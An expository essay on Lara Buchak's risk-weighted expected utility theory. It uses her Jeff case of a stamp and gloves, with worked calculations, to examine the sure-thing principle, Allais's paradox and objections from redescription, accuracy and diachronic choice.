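# Buchak's Jeff case: risk-weighted preferences and the sure-thing principle

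## The stamp, the gloves and the sure-thing principle

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose when she cannot be sure how her options will turn out. Its standard form is expected utility theory, on which a rational agent picks the option that is best on average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a set of axioms for the theory in 1944, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave another in 1954. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that the theory is too strict, and that some people who care about more than the average are rational.

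One of Buchak's examples is Jeff, who could win an Elvis stamp and a pair of gloves. He would rather be sure of getting one of the two than take a gamble that might bring him both or neither. His choice looks sensible, but whether expected utility theory can allow it depends on how much the stamp and the gloves are worth to him together, which is hard to settle.

### Gambles and expected utility

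A gamble is an option whose outcome depends on which state of the world is the actual one. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, gives the example of going out without an umbrella, which leaves the agent wet if it rains and dry if it doesn't. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility (EU) of a gamble is the average of its utilities, each weighted by its probability. For a gamble g that yields outcome x₁ in event E₁, x₂ in event E₂ and so on,

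EU(g) = p(E₁)u(x₁) + p(E₂)u(x₂) + … + p(Eₙ)u(xₙ)

where p stands for probability and u for utility. EU theory is the claim that a rational agent prefers the gamble with the higher EU, and is indifferent between gambles whose EU is the same.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, describes a man who can take a dull but stable job, which has utility 4 for him, or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing and leaving him in a miserable job (utility 1), a 50% chance of doing moderately well, which is no better for him than the stable job (4), a 29% chance of doing very well (6) and a 1% chance of making him rich (7). Its EU is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.29 × 6 + 0.01 × 7 = 4.01, slightly higher than the stable job's 4, so according to EU theory he should join the start-up. This calculation weights the miserable job only by its 20% probability. If he feels that a certain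 4 is better than a risky 4.01, he is making a mistake according to EU theory.

The utility scale has no natural zero or unit. Buchak's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), compares it to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure using different zeros and units. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, so we can set the utility of getting nothing at 0.

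### Jeff's two deals

Jeff has a choice between two deals. In the one-coin deal he flips one fair coin, and gets the stamp on heads and the gloves on tails. In the two-coin deal he flips two fair coins, and gets the stamp if the first lands heads and the gloves if the second does. To compare them, imagine that he flips both coins either way and that the one-coin deal ignores the second. There are then four states, each with probability one quarter:

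| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-coin deal | stamp | stamp | gloves | gloves |
| Two-coin deal | stamp and gloves | stamp | gloves | nothing |

Both deals give Jeff an even chance of the stamp and an even chance of the gloves. But with one coin he is certain to get exactly one of them, while with two coins he has a one-in-four chance of getting both and a one-in-four chance of getting neither. Jeff prefers the one-coin deal because he wants to be sure of getting something.

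Now suppose that the stamp and the gloves are independent goods, meaning that each adds the same value whether or not he has the other. With the utility of nothing at 0, u(both) is then simply u(stamp) + u(gloves), and the sums go like this:

EU(one-coin) = ½u(stamp) + ½u(gloves)

EU(two-coin) = ¼[u(stamp) + u(gloves)] + ¼u(stamp) + ¼u(gloves) + ¼ × 0 = ½u(stamp) + ½u(gloves)

If the stamp and the gloves have utility 10 each, the one-coin deal yields 10 in every state, while the two-coin deal yields 20, 10, 10 and 0, which also averages 10. The two goods needn't be equally valuable. If the stamp is worth 12 and the gloves 8, both deals still average 10. So EU theory implies that Jeff should be indifferent, and that any improvement to the two-coin deal, even an added penny, should make him prefer it. But someone with Jeff's reason would still prefer the one-coin deal after a penny was added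 to the other.

Rachael Briggs (2014) has a case with the same structure in *Lecture 5*, teaching notes on risk. Briggs gets a silly hat if a coin lands heads, and gets a pizza either as a consolation prize if there is no hat or on a separate coin flip. Briggs likes both things, and neither affects the enjoyment of the other, but Briggs prefers to get the pizza as a consolation prize. The table above fits this case if the hat replaces the stamp and the pizza replaces the gloves.

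All of this leans on the goods being independent. Without that assumption, the difference between the deals is

EU(two-coin) − EU(one-coin) = ¼[u(both) + u(nothing) − u(stamp) − u(gloves)]

The HT and TH columns have dropped out because both deals give the same prize there. Suppose that having both prizes is worth 16 to Jeff rather than 20, perhaps because having one makes him enjoy the other less. The two-coin deal then averages (16 + 10 + 10 + 0)/4 = 9, the one-coin deal still averages 10, and EU theory implies that Jeff should choose exactly as he does. Economists call this pattern correlation aversion, meaning that the agent prefers good luck with one good to offset bad luck with the other, rather than both turning out well or badly together. For an EU maximizer, it reflects only what bundles of goods are worth. The opposite pattern occurs with a left glove and a right glove, which are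 worth far more as a pair than apart, so someone who stood to win those should take the two-coin deal.

EU theory conflicts with Jeff's choice only if the stamp and the gloves don't interact for him. They seem about as unrelated as two goods can be, but saying that they don't interact is still a judgement about what Jeff values.

### Alice, Bob and what utility is

Buchak's example of Alice and Bob helps show whether an EU theorist can simply reject the judgement. Both prefer $50 for certain to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and doesn't have much else to buy. Bob gets as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather have $50 than risk getting nothing for the chance of $100.

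EU theory can explain their choices only by saying that u($50) − u($0) is larger than u($100) − u($50), meaning that the first $50 matters more than the second. That is true of Alice but seems to be false of Bob, who dislikes the gamble for a different reason. The textbook chapter *Risk* makes the same objection using the opposite case. Each extra dollar could matter less even to someone who loves the thrill of a risky option, so the declining value of money and aversion to risk can't be the same thing.

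Whether EU theory misrepresents Bob depends on what utility is. On the view that Buchak calls realist, utility measures a value that the agent has independently of any choice between gambles. One could learn about it in other ways, such as by asking him. Bob's utility is then linear in money, and EU theory misrepresents him. On the constructivist view, which she thinks is more popular among contemporary philosophers, the theorist constructs utility from preferences. It is whatever quantity the agent's choices maximize on average, and Bob's reports about his feelings are irrelevant. Alice and Bob have so far made the same choice, so a constructivist has no grounds for giving them different utilities.

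Jeff's case is the same as Bob's, except that a stamp and gloves replace the two lots of $50. A realist can take Jeff's word that the gloves are worth just as much to him with the stamp as without it, and conclude that EU theory can't represent him. A constructivist will answer that his choice of the one-coin deal is the evidence that the gloves' value to him does depend on whether he has the stamp.

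Asking Jeff what he would pay for the gloves wouldn't show whether the utilities of the stamp and the gloves add up. Suppose he would pay $10 for the gloves whether or not he already had the stamp. The stamp then doesn't change what the gloves are worth to him in dollars, but his utility might still depend on the total worth of everything he owns, with each further dollar's worth adding a little less than the last. He would then offer the same $10 in both situations and, as an EU maximizer, still take the one-coin deal. Briggs is more hopeful, and thinks that enough detail about a person's psychology ought to establish that two goods don't interact, without making the preference unintelligible. That is plausible about people, but it will only persuade someone who already grants that there is more to utility than preference.

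The constructivist's solution has a drawback, though. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if caution about modest sums comes from a utility function that flattens out as wealth grows, the same function implies absurd caution about large ones. In one result that Buchak reports, an agent who would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount of money, however large. Hardly anyone would do that. So if Jeff would remain cautious about small prizes however rich he became, the declining value of additional wealth is a poor explanation for his caution. Buchak's general point is that a theorist can explain a single preference by choosing utilities to fit it, and then find that those utilities commit the agent to other preferences she doesn't have.

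### The sure-thing principle

Rabin's argument requires a lot of information about the agent, including what she would choose at every level of wealth. A much smaller set of preferences can be enough to show that she doesn't maximize expected utility, if those preferences violate the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms.

*A Quantum-Conceptual Explanation of Violations of Expected Utility in Economics* (2010) retells the story that inspired Savage's sure-thing principle. A businessman is thinking of buying a piece of property and considers the outcome of the next presidential election relevant. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and decides that he would. He decides the same for the Republican. So he should buy, even though he doesn't know who will win.

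The axiom itself concerns outcomes that two gambles share. If two gambles give the same outcome in some states, the preference between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has it in symbols. Write f_E h for the gamble that matches f if event E happens and matches h if it doesn't, and ≽ for "the agent likes at least as much as". Then for all such gambles,

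f_E h ≽ g_E h if and only if f_E j ≽ g_E j

Here h and j are two different outcomes that might occur if E does not. Replacing one with the other changes both gambles in the same way, so it should not change the preference between them.

Any EU maximizer obeys this, and the reason takes only a line or two of algebra, which *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025) goes through for a broad class of risk measures. Split the EU of each gamble into the part that comes from states in E and the part that comes from the other states. The second part is the same for both gambles, so it cancels when one subtracts:

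EU(f_E h) − EU(g_E h) = the sum, over the states s in E, of p(s)[u(f(s)) − u(g(s))]

There is no h left on the right-hand side. Put j in its place and the difference is what it was before.

### Four deals that no utilities fit

Jeff's preference for the one-coin deal doesn't violate the sure-thing principle. No single preference could, because the principle connects one preference with another. But his two deals share their outcomes in HT and TH, which is just the shape that the principle applies to, and it only takes a small extension of the case to produce a violation. (The extension is an illustration and doesn't come from Buchak.)

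We add a large cash prize to the HH outcome of the two-coin deal and call the result the prize deal. Suppose Jeff still prefers the one-coin deal, because he could still get nothing from the prize deal. We then replace the outcomes the two deals share, the stamp in HT and the gloves in TH, with nothing in both deals.

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-coin deal | stamp | stamp | gloves | gloves |
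| Prize deal | stamp, gloves and prize | stamp | gloves | nothing |
| Stripped one-coin deal | stamp | nothing | nothing | gloves |
| Stripped prize deal | stamp, gloves and prize | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The one-coin deal appealed to Jeff because it came with a guarantee. The stripped version has no guarantee and gives him an even chance of a single good. The stripped prize deal gives him a one-in-four chance of the stamp, the gloves and the cash. He may well leave with nothing with either deal, so suppose that he chooses the prize deal.

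Write u(all) for the utility of the stamp, the gloves and the prize together. For the original pair,

EU(prize) − EU(one-coin) = ¼[u(all) + u(stamp) + u(gloves) + u(nothing)] − ¼[2u(stamp) + 2u(gloves)]

= ¼[u(all) + u(nothing) − u(stamp) − u(gloves)]

and for the stripped pair,

EU(stripped prize) − EU(stripped one-coin) = ¼[u(all) + 3u(nothing)] − ¼[u(stamp) + u(gloves) + 2u(nothing)]

= ¼[u(all) + u(nothing) − u(stamp) − u(gloves)]

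The two differences are identical. Jeff's choice of the one-coin deal over the prize deal requires the bracket to be negative, but his choice of the stripped prize deal requires it to be positive, so no utilities fit both choices. It no longer matters whether the goods are independent, whether the prize makes the gloves seem dull, or whether utility is a real quantity or a construction. Even a constructivist can't represent Jeff as an EU maximizer.

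How believable these choices are depends on the size of the prize. If it is tiny, the stripped prize deal isn't tempting, and if it is a fortune, Jeff would be silly to insist on his guarantee. In between, there seems to be a range of prizes that are worth chasing only when he has no security to lose. An EU maximizer has no such range, because any prize big enough for him to chase in one pair is big enough in the other. The argument assumes that "nothing" is the same outcome wherever it appears in the table. Some defenders of EU theory deny this, arguing that getting nothing after passing up a sure thing is worse than just getting nothing.

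Jeff's pair of choices is a stipulation, but real people choose in the same way. The best-known evidence is a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Buchak gives it with these figures. The first choice is between L1, a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing, and L2, an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing. The second is between L3, which has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and L4, which is $1 million for certain. Most people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Arif Ahmed, in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, sets the four out state by state, in effect as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

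| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

L1 and L3 differ only in the last column, and so do L2 and L4. That column is the shared outcome in each choice, like HT and TH in Jeff's deals, so by the sure-thing principle it should make no difference. An EU maximizer prefers L1 to L2 only if 0.1u($5 million) + 0.01u($0) is greater than 0.11u($1 million), and prefers L4 to L3 only if it is smaller, so no utility function allows both preferences.

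*Risk* reports that many people still seem to reason this way when the prizes are £1,000 and £1,200 rather than millions, and a ball from an urn replaces the ticket. Briggs calls diminishing marginal utility an "implausible" explanation for the hat and the pizza, and an "unworkable" one for Allais's lotteries. Likewise, it is an implausible explanation for Jeff's original choice and an unworkable one for the four deals.

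These examples don't show that people who choose this way are rational. As Ahmed remarks, a mismatch between Savage's theory and what people actually do may be irrelevant to what they ought to do. But the choices in the examples share a reason that one can state and understand. EU theory has a feature that Buchak calls global neutrality. As Ahmed explains it, improving the outcome in one state by a fixed amount of utility adds the same amount to the value of the whole gamble, whatever happens in the other states. For Jeff, however, the gloves in TT matter more when the other three states already bring him something, because they then guarantee that he gets something, and less when HT and TH bring him nothing anyway. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for this by adding the agent's attitude to risk to utility and probability.

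## How risk-weighted expected utility accounts for Jeff's choice

Buchak's theory starts from the ordinary formula for expected utility, written in an unusual way. Take a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂, and let p be the probability of the better one. Its EU is (1 − p)u(x₁) + pu(x₂), which rearranges to

EU = u(x₁) + p[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

Written this way, the gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome, which is the least the agent can get, plus the possible gain in utility times the probability of that gain. For example, a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth u($0) plus half the difference between u($100) and u($0).

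Buchak objects only to the last part. She agrees that a larger improvement should count for more, and so should a likelier one, but she doesn't see why the weight has to be the probability itself. To someone who cares about guarantees, an even chance of an improvement may be worth less than half of it. So she replaces p with r(p), where r is the agent's risk function:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

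This is the gamble's risk-weighted expected utility (REU). The risk function r turns a probability into a weight between 0 and 1. r never decreases as the probability rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, so impossible improvements get no weight and certain ones get full weight. If r(p) = p, REU equals EU, so Buchak's theory permits everything that EU theory permits.

For gambles with more outcomes, rank them from worst to best and climb the ranking one step at a time. Each step up counts for its size, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that far:

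REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. In one of Buchak's examples, a gamble has an even chance of paying $1, and otherwise pays either $2 or $4, which are equally likely. So the agent can count on $1, has a ½ chance of at least $1 more, and has a ¼ chance of another $2 on top of that. If every dollar is worth the same to her, the EU is 1 + ½ + 2(¼) = 2, and the REU is 1 + r(½) + 2r(¼).

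### Convex risk functions

Buchak's working example of a risk function is r(p) = p². With it, and with utility linear in money, the coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth only $25. The function is convex, meaning its curve gets steeper as p rises, so raising the probability of an improvement from 0 to ¼ adds 1/16 to its weight, while raising it from ¾ to 1 adds 7/16. Buchak says that people with convex risk functions prefer to "get to certainty". A risk-averse person in REU theory is someone with a convex risk function, whatever the shape of their utility function, whereas in EU theory it is someone for whom each further dollar adds less utility.

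If there are four equally likely states and r(p) = p², the worst outcome gets 7/16 of the weight, the next 5/16, then 3/16, and the best 1/16. These weights depend on an outcome's rank within its gamble, not on the state, so a state that holds the worst outcome of one gamble and the best of another gets a different weight in each. Ahmed gives the example of a coin flip to win or lose $1. Its REU is −0.5, so the agent would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. Making it acceptable would take an extra 67 cents on the losing side or an extra $2 on the winning side.

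Concave functions have the opposite effect. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* uses the square root of p as an example. With that function, the flip between $0 and $100 would be worth about $71.

### Scoring the one-coin and two-coin deals

Suppose that the stamp has utility 3 for Jeff and the gloves 1, and that they are independent goods, so both together have utility 4. Each deal has an EU of 2. The probabilities that matter for REU are those of doing at least so well:

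| Jeff does at least as well as getting | Step up in utility | Probability with one coin | Probability with two coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gloves | 1 | 1 | ¾ |
| the stamp | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| both | 1 | 0 | ¼ |

With r(p) = p², the scores are

REU(one-coin) = 1 × r(1) + 2 × r(½) + 1 × r(0) = 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5

REU(two-coin) = 1 × r(¾) + 2 × r(½) + 1 × r(¼) = 0.5625 + 0.5 + 0.0625 = 1.125

So Jeff prefers the one-coin deal. The two deals differ only in where they put a quarter of the probability. The one-coin deal puts it on the bottom step, which raises the chance of getting at least one good from ¾ to 1. The two-coin deal puts it on the top step, which raises the chance of getting both from 0 to ¼. The two steps are the same size because the goods are independent, so an EU maximizer is indifferent between the deals. But Jeff gives the increase from ¾ to 1 seven times the weight of the increase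 from 0 to ¼.

None of this depends on the particular numbers. As long as the gloves are worth no more than the stamp,

REU(one-coin) = u(gloves) + r(½)[u(stamp) − u(gloves)]

REU(two-coin) = r(¾)u(gloves) + r(½)[u(stamp) − u(gloves)] + r(¼)u(gloves)

and subtracting the second from the first leaves

u(gloves) × [1 − r(¼) − r(¾)]

If the gloves are worth something to Jeff but no more than the stamp, he prefers the one-coin deal exactly when r(¼) + r(¾) is less than 1. Any risk function that lies below p between 0 and 1 meets this condition, including every strictly convex one. (If the gloves are worth more than the stamp, the same reasoning holds with the two swapped.) With r(p) = p², the one-coin deal's risk-weighted expected utility is higher by ⅜ of the gloves' utility, so adding a penny to the two-coin deal won't change Jeff's mind unless the gloves are worth almost nothing to him.

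The condition doesn't include r(½). Someone with r(¼) = 0.3, r(½) = 0.45 and r(¾) = 0.7 would be cautious about an ordinary coin flip and still be indifferent between Jeff's two deals. Jeff's choice therefore shows something about his attitude to risk that his choice about a single coin flip wouldn't.

### Scoring the four deals

The harder test is the extended case, where Jeff picks the one-coin deal over the prize deal but reverses his choice when the outcomes in HT and TH become nothing. No utilities allow this in EU theory. Let the stamp and the gloves now have utility 1 each and the prize 4, with all three independent, and keep r(p) = p²:

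| | HH | HT | TH | TT | EU | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-coin deal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prize deal | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.875 |
| Stripped one-coin deal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Stripped prize deal | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.375 |

EU ranks the prize deal higher by 1 in both pairs, while REU ranks the one-coin deal higher in the first pair and the prize deal higher in the second. In both pairs, choosing the prize deal over the one-coin deal gains Jeff 5 in HH and loses him 1 in TT. The gain adds 5/16 to REU in each pair because HH gives the prize deal's best outcome in both. The loss lowers REU by 7/16 in the first pair, where it removes a guarantee, but by only 3/16 in the second, where it reduces his chance of getting anything from ½ to ¼.

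With these utilities, the reversal happens for any prize worth more than 2 and less than 6.

The same explanation applies to Allais's paradox. Buchak shows that REU theory allows the common choices only if r(0.11) − r(0.1) is less than 1 − r(0.99). This means an extra percentage point of probability must matter more when it raises 99% to 100% than when it raises 10% to 11%. For r(p) = p², the two differences are 0.0199 and 0.0021, respectively.

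### What remains of the sure-thing principle

Jeff's two choices among the four deals together violate the sure-thing principle, so REU theory can't accept the principle in full. It keeps the principle only for gambles under which the states fall in the same order from worst to best. Such gambles are called comonotonic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the restricted version the comonotonic sure-thing principle.

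Suppose again that the stamp is worth 3 and the gloves 1, but that in both deals a concert ticket worth 2 replaces the stamp in HT and the gloves in TH. HH is still the best state in both deals and TT the worst, so Jeff's preference must stay the same, and the gap between the deals is still 0.375. If Jeff instead gets nothing in HT and TH, TT is no longer the worst state of the one-coin deal, because it still brings him the gloves. Since the order of the states has changed, his preference may change too.

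Buchak's axiom states the restriction in terms of tradeoffs. Suppose a coin flip pays $0 on heads and $170 on tails, and an agent is indifferent to giving up $20 on tails for $10 more on heads. Suppose she would also accept this trade when heads pays $100 and tails $170, and when heads pays $0 and tails $70. EU theory then requires her to accept it when heads pays $100 and tails $70. But the $20 comes from the better outcome in the first three flips and from the worse outcome in the fourth. Someone with linear utility and r(½) = ⅓ accepts the first three trades and refuses the fourth. Buchak compares this to taking $20 from one person to give another $10, which might be fair if the money goes from the best-off to the worst-off, but not the other way round.

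REU theory also satisfies stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every level of utility, it gives at least as high a probability of reaching at least that level, and for some level a higher one. Because r never decreases, a dominating gamble can't have a lower REU, and it has a higher one if r is strictly increasing. Neither of Jeff's original deals dominates the other, since the one-coin deal gives him a better chance of getting something and the two-coin deal gives him a better chance of getting both.

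Some ways of allowing for risk fail this test. Allais proposed adjusting a gamble's EU for its standard deviation and skewness. A crude rule of that type subtracts twice the standard deviation from the EU. A gamble with an even chance of utility 10 or 0 has an EU of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so it scores −5. An agent using this rule would prefer a certain utility of 0, even though the gamble could never leave her with less.

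### The representation theorem

So far, the utilities and the risk function have simply been stipulated, but Buchak's representation theorem shows how to recover them from preferences. If an agent's preferences satisfy seven axioms, she always prefers the gamble with the higher REU. Only one probability function and one risk function fit her preferences, and they also settle her utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The axioms are stated only in terms of preferences. For example, one requires preferences to be complete and transitive, and another requires the agent to prefer a gamble with a better outcome in every state.

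The theorem combines earlier results by Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker and by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler. It replaces EU theory's unrestricted tradeoff axiom with two weaker ones, the restricted tradeoff axiom and strong comparative probability. The latter says that if an agent would rather have the better of two prizes depend on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the two prizes are and whatever else the gamble contains. An agent who satisfies this axiom has stable beliefs about how likely events are.

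In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak explains which preferences correspond to the utility, probability and risk functions. An agent's utilities correspond to which tradeoffs she treats as equal among gambles in which the events have the same order from worst to best. Her probabilities correspond to which events she would rather bet on, and her risk function corresponds to how much compensation she would need elsewhere in a gamble for a loss in its best event.

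If a constructivist knows enough of Jeff's other preferences, she can test whether his stamp and gloves interact without relying on the disputed choice. She can work out his utilities from tradeoffs that don't change the order of the states from worst to best, then check whether the gloves add the same utility with the stamp as without it. The check may show that the two do interact.

However, Briggs points out in a review of the book that the theorem needs an implausibly rich set of acts, though versions of EU theory based on Savage's framework have the same problem. The theorem also can't show that its axioms are the right ones, so an EU theorist can accept the proof and still insist that a rational agent obeys EU theory's stronger axioms.

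The formula is older than Buchak's book. In 1982 the economist John Quiggin published anticipated utility theory, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. Economists call such theories rank-dependent. Quiggin takes the probabilities as given, while Buchak derives them from the agent's preferences along with r. Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed later in the 1980s, attaches weights directly to events, so it can't separate what an agent believes from how she treats risk.

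Quiggin's theory gives the same scores as Buchak's for Jeff's fair coins, where nobody disputes the probabilities. In this case, Buchak adds the claim that an agent who chooses by these scores may be perfectly rational.

### Infinite caution

Concern for the worst case is greatest at the limit of Buchak's formula, where the risk function is 0 for every probability below 1. An agent with this function considers only the worst outcome, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. She would be indifferent between the gloves for certain and the one-coin deal, even though the one-coin deal could get her the more valuable stamp and would get her nothing worse than the gloves. An agent who follows maximin therefore respects stochastic dominance only in the weak sense that she never prefers the dominated gamble.

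In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran (2026) avoids this by letting the weights rise to infinity instead of 1, as with the function −log(1 − p). A larger finite maximum would change nothing, because rescaling the weights would give back one of Buchak's functions. With infinite weight on the worst outcome, the gamble with the better worst outcome is always preferred. If the worst outcomes are equally good, the gambles are ranked by their other outcomes, each of which has a finite positive weight, so any improvement still makes a gamble better.

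Under this function, Jeff refuses the prize deal in the first pair however large the prize is, because the one-coin deal guarantees him something. In the stripped pair he might get nothing either way, so he takes the prize deal if the prize is worth more than about 0.41. Turning down any fortune to be sure of a pair of gloves is extreme but not incoherent.

Easwaran also considers functions that give infinite weight to both the worst and the best outcome. An agent with such a function couldn't compare Jeff's original deals, because the one-coin deal has the better worst outcome and the two-coin deal has the better best outcome.

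When only one position has infinite weight, Easwaran's rule violates just two of Buchak's axioms, both of which rule out infinite weights. With more than one such position, preferences can also be incomplete.

### Why r is neither a belief nor a desire

Buchak's case for treating r as part of rationality starts from the view that decision theory is a theory of means-end reasoning, of how to pursue what one wants. Utilities represent how much the agent wants each end, and probabilities represent how likely each act is to bring it about. Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities aren't enough to reach a decision. Jeff knows how much he wants the stamp and the gloves, and he knows that the coins are fair. He still has to decide whether making sure of one good is a better way to get things he wants than leaving open the possibility of both. Someone else could agree with him about every utility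 and probability and choose differently, without either of them having misjudged the prizes or the coins.

Buchak says this third judgement, r, measures how Jeff goes about getting the things he wants, and is neither a belief nor a desire. If r were a belief, Jeff would be a pessimist who thinks that bad outcomes are especially likely. But he would be just as happy to get the stamp on tails and the gloves on heads, and he would bet on either side of the coin at the same odds. If he thought each side became more likely whenever it brought the worse prize, he would have no settled opinion about the coin. Nor does r measure a desire to avoid risk, which would make safety a third prize alongside the stamp and the gloves.

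The first half of this argument is convincing. Utilities and probabilities don't rank gambles without a rule for combining them, and taking the average is one such rule. But it doesn't follow that people may choose different rules. Buchak herself says that EU theory assumes there is a single correct way to combine them, r(p) = p. She thinks that rationality no more dictates one risk function than it dictates one set of desires, and that EU theorists have to show otherwise. They can reply that r is more like a rule of inference than a desire, and that having different beliefs doesn't entitle people to reason from them in different ways.

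## Objections to counting Jeff as rational, and the replies

An EU theorist who finds Jeff's choices sensible can keep the theory by saying that the tables of outcomes leave out something he cares about, since getting nothing is worse for him when he has passed up a guarantee. Decision theorists call this defence redescription because it redescribes the outcomes to include features of the gamble, such as regret or the risk run.

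### Redescribing the outcomes

If the stamp and the gloves still have utility 1 each and the cash prize 4, but ending up with nothing after giving up a guarantee has utility −d instead of 0, the EU of the prize deal is (6 + 1 + 1 − d)/4. This is less than the one-coin deal's 1 if d is greater than 4. Neither deal in the stripped pair offers a guarantee, so ending up with nothing still has utility 0 there, and the stripped prize deal still has the higher EU, 1.5 to 0.5. One utility function now fits all four choices, but only if Jeff minds losing his guarantee more than he would enjoy the prize. His preference between the original one-coin and two-coin deals only requires d to be greater than 0.

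Ordinary regret can't explain why Jeff chooses differently in the two pairs of deals. In both pairs, when both coins land tails, the deal he turned down would have brought him the gloves. Regret about that makes the prize deal worse by the same amount each time.

Buchak worries that this strategy has no obvious stopping point. If a theorist may describe outcomes in any detail and give them any utilities, she can attribute almost any utility function to Jeff, and any beliefs about the coins. If she accepts limits, Buchak thought, she won't find consistent utilities at all. *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (Pettigrew 2020) offers a method that avoids both problems. It treats "both goods, won through the two-coin deal" as a separate outcome, and multiplies its ordinary utility by the weight that REU theory gives it, divided by its probability. With r(p) = p², the multipliers in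 the two-coin deal are 0.25 for both goods, 1 for a single good and 1.75 for nothing. The probability-weighted average of the new utilities is 0.625, which equals the deal's REU. The same method represents every REU maximizer as an EU maximizer.

Buchak had expected ties to defeat any such recipe. HT and TH are equally good for Jeff, and their weights are 5/16 and 3/16 or the reverse, depending on which one the theorist lists first. Pettigrew avoids the problem by treating tied outcomes together, and she concedes that this works. Her remaining objection is that the new utilities make no sense as a record of what Jeff wants. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so adding 10 to every utility should change nothing, but it changes the new utilities like this:

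| Outcome of the two-coin deal | Utility | Redescribed utility | Utility plus 10 | Redescribed utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both goods | 2 | 0.5 | 12 | 3 |
| one good | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 17.5 |

Winning both goods ranks below winning one on the original scale, and winning nothing ranks highest on the shifted scale. Both scales represent the same preferences among deals, so neither can show how Jeff ranks the outcomes.

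Some philosophers don't mind if redescription makes EU theory fit everyone. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, argues that utility should cover everything an agent ultimately cares about, however odd, and that any behaviour can then conform to EU theory. He thinks the dispute is largely verbal, because economists use "utility" for the value of material goods and philosophers use it more broadly. He may be right about the word, but on his view the sure-thing principle no longer rules anything out, so an argument that Jeff is irrational can't rest on EU theory.

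### Estimating what a gamble is worth

Pettigrew's objection treats the value an agent puts on a gamble as an estimate of the utility it will turn out to have. Suppose one bet pays the gloves if a coin lands heads, and another pays them if it lands tails. An EU maximizer values each bet at 0.5, while Jeff values each at 0.25. However the coin lands, one bet will turn out to be worth 1 and the other 0. The squared errors add up to 0.5 for the EU maximizer and 0.625 for Jeff, so Jeff's estimates are further from the truth either way. Pettigrew proves that for any agent who doesn't maximize EU, some set of EU estimates is closer to the truth than the agent's own, whatever happens.

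This shows only that Jeff's numbers are poor estimates, not that he will choose a bad deal. Buchak replies that the numbers are meant to rank deals as means to what Jeff wants, not to estimate their value, and that he cares more about getting things right where the outcome is bad. Counting all errors alike assumes that he shouldn't. She concedes that an REU theorist therefore can't describe agents as trying to estimate the value of their options accurately in the ordinary sense. This seems a minor drawback, because Jeff's aim was to get a stamp or some gloves.

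### Learning whether the coins match

Rachael Briggs objects that an agent who violates the sure-thing principle can end up worse off, by her own standards, than she needed to be. This objection doesn't depend on what the numbers mean. Briggs uses Allais's lotteries, but Jeff's deals can illustrate the problem too.

Suppose Jeff holds the one-coin deal and may swap it for the prize deal after hearing whether the two coins match. At the start he prefers the one-coin deal, which he values at 1, to the prize deal, which he values at 0.875. If he hears that the coins match, the one-coin deal is still worth 1 to him, but the prize deal is now an even chance of 6 or 0, which is worth 1.5, so he will swap. If they don't match, the two deals give him the same outcome. Keeping the option to swap therefore amounts to taking the prize deal. Jeff can foresee this, so he would pay 0.1 to make the swap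 impossible, which leaves him with 0.9 in every state. But he could have had 1 in every state by paying nothing and not swapping.

Briggs's premises are that REU theory sometimes permits an agent to choose a strategy when another available strategy is better in every state, and that choosing such a strategy is irrational. Whether Jeff does so depends on how he plans ahead.

A naive chooser does whatever looks best now and ignores what he will prefer later. If a naive Jeff starts with the prize deal, he will pay 0.1 to swap it for the one-coin deal and, if the coins match, another 0.1 to swap back. He ends up with 5.8, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.2 in the four states, when he could have had 6, 1, 1 and 0 for free. Buchak agrees that this is irrational. A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and treats them as fixed, like the Jeff who pays 0.1 to bind himself. A resolute chooser picks the best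 plan at the start and sticks to it. A resolute Jeff pays nothing, refuses to swap, and gets 1 in every state.

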